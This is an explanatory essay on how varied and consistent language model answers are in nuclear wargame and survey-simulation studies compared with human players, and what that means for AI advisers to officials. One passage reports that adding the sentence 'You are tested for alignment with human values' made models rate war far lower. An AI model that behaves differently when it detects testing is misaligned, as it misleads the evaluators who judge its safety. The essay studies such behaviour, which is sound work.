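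These figures imply that two answers to the same escalation prompt matched roughly 60 to 70 percent of the time. People repeated 53 percent of their choices when Park and colleagues had them play economic games twice. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to their scenarios. But the figures give no reason to assume that a model's answers vary less than a person's when the same task is repeated.

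How consistent a model looks also depends on how finely one scores its answers. On 76 percent of the escalation prompts, a model's five runs agreed on whether to threaten or use nuclear weapons, even if they differed in other ways. On the other 24 percent, some runs chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use and others chose a non-nuclear option. These mixed prompts produced 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, so a single run could have made it look either restrained or reckless.

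Some of the disagreement could come from shuffling the options rather than chance. That effect is probably small for escalation, since the models chose the option in each of the five positions between 16.5 and 22.7 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected if position made no difference.

The models also differed widely from each other. The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, and 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in how they answered. The nuclear share varied even more with the country being advised, averaging 31 percent across models for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States.

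More consistent models were not always more restrained. GLM and DeepSeek were the two most escalatory models and the two least consistent, but Gemini, the most consistent, chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

### Another language, or one more sentence

Translating a prompt can also change a model's answers. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a board game between two invented countries. Only one of them, Alpha, has nuclear weapons. Launching them destroys the other side and wins the game at once, with no possible retaliation. The model advises Alpha, which may be far behind, level or far ahead. Touchent ran each situation 30 times per model in each of four languages. The table gives some of the launch rates, in percent:

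| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93 | 17 | 90 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far ahead | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, far ahead | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, far ahead | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |

In 59 of the full study's 108 combinations of model, situation and language, the model either always launched or never did. Models were much more consistent than in the nuclear benchmark, partly because Touchent counted only whether the model launched and designed the game so that launching always won.

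Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in 30 English runs when the sides were level, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0 to 11 percent. In Portuguese, it launched 30 percent of the time. More English runs would have narrowed the interval without revealing the difference. Launch rates also varied with instructions about reasoning. When Alpha was far ahead, telling Claude Sonnet to write out its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, while telling it to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt gave 37 percent.

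In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked twenty models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, given five facts such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Each fact could be low or high, which made 32 scenarios, and each model rated every scenario ten times. A second condition differed by a single sentence, with the prompt beginning "You are tested for alignment with human values". In that condition, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and the standard deviation from 20.3 to 9.2.

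That standard deviation combines differences between models, scenarios and repeated runs, so it doesn't isolate run-to-run variation. Part of the fall also occurs because ratings near zero have little room to vary. Still, a model that looks peaceful and steady in a test may be reacting to the test. Researchers who compare it with human players should check how it plays when nothing in the prompt mentions testing.

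### Narrower than people

Most of the evidence that models vary less than people comes from outside wargames, and the studies differ in what model data they compare with the human data.

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared variation among models with variation among people. They gave 108 people in China and 24 model configurations 42 disputes over property, such as a necklace that one person made from another's gold. Each person or model divided 100 points among the claimants. The models had no personas, and each answered five times. Along the main dimensions on which people disagreed, the models' answers had 32.6 percent of the human variance, or about 57 percent of the human standard deviation.

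On a scale where 1 means identical answers, pairs of people averaged 0.700, pairs of one person and one model 0.698, and pairs of models 0.829. A model's answers were about as similar to a person's as another person's were, so the models' lower variation showed only when Xiao and colleagues compared them with one another. In a dispute over a tent that a couple had shared, one group of people gave the buyer about 51 points and another gave all 100. The models clustered between the two groups, around 70, much like the invented model that scored 20 when every human team scored near 10 or near 30.

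*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compared repeated runs of each of eleven models, all now old, with the decisions of many people in nine business experiments, such as ordering stock and bidding in auctions. The models often reproduced the average effects but bunched their answers on a few values. Each set of answers came from one model without personas, so any single player would show some of that narrowness. It is more telling that people kept adjusting their decisions from round to round within a game, while the model often settled on one quantity.

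Models often vary less than people even when given personas built from real people, which ought to restore the differences between players. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined four datasets from such personas. The typical standard deviation of the models' answers to a question was 63, 58 and 49 percent of the human one in three datasets, and 99 percent in the fourth, a political survey.

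Part of the gap comes from chance variation in people's answers. The 63 percent figure is for GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all run-to-run variation, while people's answers still include chance variation. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61 percent of the variance in people's answers to a question is stable over time. A model that perfectly imitated the stable part would therefore have 78 percent of the human standard deviation (the square root of 0.61). That leaves the difference between 78 and 63 percent to be explained.

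The same correction applies to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which gave 31 models personas based on 30 real employees and ran each persona 20 times. On one question, the personas' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the employees. Averaging 20 runs removes most of the chance variation, but the employees answered only once, so their figure still includes it. If 61 percent of the human variance is stable here too, the comparable human figure is about 0.65, and the models still look less varied than people, but by much less.

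The missing answers are often the extreme ones. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), 374 people who had not used the internet in the past month chose the lowest category in 78 percent of their answers about using a PC. Model personas described as not having used the internet in the past month chose it only 17 percent of the time and mostly picked the next category up. A similar pattern in a wargame would remove the most forceful and the most conciliatory plays.

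Newer models still vary less than people do. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave a public policy survey to personas played by GPT-6-sol. On a housing question, 98.8 percent of the personas put the same option in their top two, compared with 33.7 percent of people.

### Why answers bunch together

At temperature *T*, the software raises the model's probability for each possible answer to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 therefore replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling. If a model gives two options 90 and 10 percent, they become 75 and 25 percent. If the starting probabilities are 99.9 and 0.1 percent, they become 97 and 3 percent, so the model will still choose the first option nearly every time.

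Brousse and Radpour saw this in practice: their model's answers stayed almost the same from temperature 0 to 2. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) shows how much models differ in this respect. Three models and a group of people gave the first word that came to mind in response to a cue word. The table shows the average number of different answers per cue:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
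|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| People | 38.4 | – |

It is less certain why one answer holds so much of the probability. A often suspected cause is *preference training*, in which people or other models compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Suchecki and Florès cite research that found less variety in models after such training, but they point out that this doesn't prove it narrowed the answers of the models they tested. A direct test would give the same scenarios to one model before and after preference training.

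Suchecki and Florès identify another cause that affects personas in particular. They built 14,000 personas from real Europeans' survey answers. Among the real people, profiles accounted for 19 percent of the variance in answers to attitude questions. In the models, the profile produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation. Real people with the same profile disagree, while the models mostly gave the answer that seemed typical of that profile.

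As a result, a model's total spread can be close to the human spread even when the variation comes from different sources. The figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost 90 percent of the human variance overall, with most of it coming from differences between profiles. In a wargame, a model like this might make every general hawkish and every diplomat cautious. Its standard deviation could then match that of human players even though it produced no dovish generals.

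### Attempts to widen the spread

The easiest way to make a model's answers vary more is to raise the temperature. Zhang and colleagues tried nine settings from 0.5 to 4.0 with one Qwen model, and its answers generally moved closer to the human distribution as the temperature rose. Above 1.5, though, the model often failed to produce a usable answer, and the researchers dropped runs that failed three times. The best setting also varied between experiments, so a wargame designer would need human results to find it, and would have less need of the model with enough of those results.

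Researchers sometimes lower the temperature to make results reproducible, but in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), doing so worsened the match to human survey answers with every kind of prompt.

Personas help somewhat in some tasks. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models imitate 52 young Koreans choosing instant noodles under twelve promotions. Presenting each persona as a structured list instead of a paragraph reduced the average distance between the models' distributions and the human ones from 0.283 to 0.237, where 0 is a perfect match. But a simple rule that ignored the promotion and repeated the overall human distribution matched the number of packs people would buy better than any model did. In Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, even extreme personas made no significant difference.

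Personas also work worst in the cases that matter most in a wargame. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports the lowest accuracy on questions that divide people and for respondents with rare patterns of answers. Both conditions apply to a team that uses nuclear weapons when nine in ten teams do not.

Asking the model to reason before answering has mixed effects. In several of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it moved the average closer to the human one but did little to improve the spread. In the noodle study, it made the match with human answers worse, and structured reasoning was worse than free-form reasoning. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing out a justification commits the model to one answer.

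Training the model on human answers (*fine-tuning*) can widen the spread considerably. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, it raised the typical standard deviation from 63 to 93 percent of the human one. However, the fine-tuned model was worse at predicting how a particular person's answers to particular questions would differ from the average. That is acceptable if a designer only wants a varied group of players, but not if the model is supposed to represent a named official. Fine-tuning also needs human data, and few wargames have been played even a hundred times.

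Another approach is to ask the model for the distribution itself. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) has each persona give a probability for every option, then averages the probabilities across personas. Suppose a hundred personas each assign 70 percent to option A and 30 percent to option B. If each named only its more likely option, A would get every vote, but averaging the probabilities keeps B at 30 percent.

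No published wargame study appears to have tried this. It would give the designer a forecast instead of a player, and like the published rates for human teams, the forecast would not show which actions the same team combines. To produce whole plays, the designer would have to draw one choice from the forecast, ask the model for a new forecast given the choices so far, and repeat. The model's estimates could also be wrong, so they would need checking against human plays.

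### Models in place of a group of players

When a set of model runs stands in for a sample of human players, it fails if it varies too little, because the designer wanted to see the range of things people might do. Low variation affects estimates of extreme outcomes the most. Suppose that escalation scores follow a bell curve and that 9 percent of human teams score high enough to use nuclear weapons. If a set of model runs has the same mean but only 57 percent of the human standard deviation, the figure in the ownership study, fewer than 1 percent of the runs will reach that level. In 97 plays, about nine human teams would be expected to use nuclear weapons but only about one model run, with a 40 percent chance that no model run would.

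The averages would match, yet a government that used the model runs to judge the risk of nuclear use would underestimate it roughly tenfold.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that any of this can be fixed. Cohen argues that human players bring grudges, personal loyalties and forgetfulness to a game, and that these help it resemble real conflict. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't test this claim. A designer could write a grudge into a model's persona, but the survey evidence suggests that the model would then act out a typical grudge, with little of the variety found among people who hold one.

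Using several models instead of one widens the spread, but perhaps not enough. Together, the 24 configurations in the ownership study had only a third of the human variance. The models in the nuclear benchmark differed more clearly from one another, so a mixture might come closer to the human variance in a crisis game. Measuring how much closer would require human answers to the same scenarios.

### One adviser for many officials

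A model that advises officials doesn't have to represent a population, so the narrowness of its answers is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when many officials consult the same model. Suppose that one adviser in ten, human or model, would misread a certain kind of crisis. If twenty officials each have their own human adviser, and the advisers err independently, two officials will get bad advice on average. The chance that ten or more do is about 1 in 140,000. If all twenty consult one model that always gives the same answer, the average is still two, but there is a one in ten chance that all twenty get bad advice.

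Each official faces the same 10 percent risk in both cases, so judging one answer at a time would show no difference between the two arrangements. A percentile rank would also miss the difference, because one adviser more forceful than 90 percent of people is not unusual, even though twenty of them in one government would be.

The example exaggerates the contrast because human advisers are not independent, since they attend the same staff colleges and read the same intelligence. Models also vary from run to run, so twenty officials who asked DeepSeek about one crisis might get both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. This variation would make their mistakes differ somewhat, but any consistent bias in the model would affect all of them.

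Consulting a second model may help less than hoped. Taubenfeld and colleagues studied everyday dilemmas on which ten people had split about evenly. When one model answered such a dilemma twenty times, more than 91 percent of its answers agreed on average. When ten models from different families answered once each, agreement was still above 83 percent. The human figure of 50 percent is slightly too low for a fair comparison, because Taubenfeld and colleagues chose the dilemmas for their even split. Ten new people choosing as if by coin toss would show about 62 percent agreement, which is still much lower than the models' agreement.

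Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one option, so models might present both sides more often in ordinary use. Models from different companies also differ more on nuclear escalation, which would make a second opinion more informative. But they share some leanings there too, since seven of the eight models in the benchmark chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

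Shared instructions are another source of correlated errors. In Chupilkin's study, the extra sentence lowered each of the 20 models' average ratings, by between 5 and 27 points. If a ministry put a sentence with a similar effect into its advisory system's standard prompt, the advice to every official would shift at once, even if departments used different models.

### Why an adviser should be steady

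Officials may nevertheless want an adviser that varies very little. If a model given the same facts recommends talks on Monday and a strike on Tuesday, chance influenced at least one of the recommendations. Jensen and colleagues warn that such inconsistency could affect how much decision-makers trust a model, and that changing answers are not a sound basis for high-stakes decisions. Taubenfeld and colleagues note that users value consistency, and do not argue that an assistant should choose its advice at random from the range of human opinion.

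A model that varies little is also easier to check before anyone relies on it. If it leans strongly towards force, testers will see that within a few dozen runs. But if a model recommends a nuclear strike once in a thousand runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

An adviser could give the same recommendation every time and still say that experienced people disagree on the question, with the main reasons on each side. This differs from recommending a compromise, as the models did over the shared tent, where their answer matched neither group's view.

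A model's advice should stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options or, in most cases, the language of the briefing, but it should be free to change when the facts of the crisis do. With Chupilkin's extra sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average rating of 0.06 out of 100 across all 32 scenarios. Its advice was almost perfectly consistent, but an official could not have used it to distinguish a war with few civilian victims and a good chance of success from one with many victims and little hope of winning.
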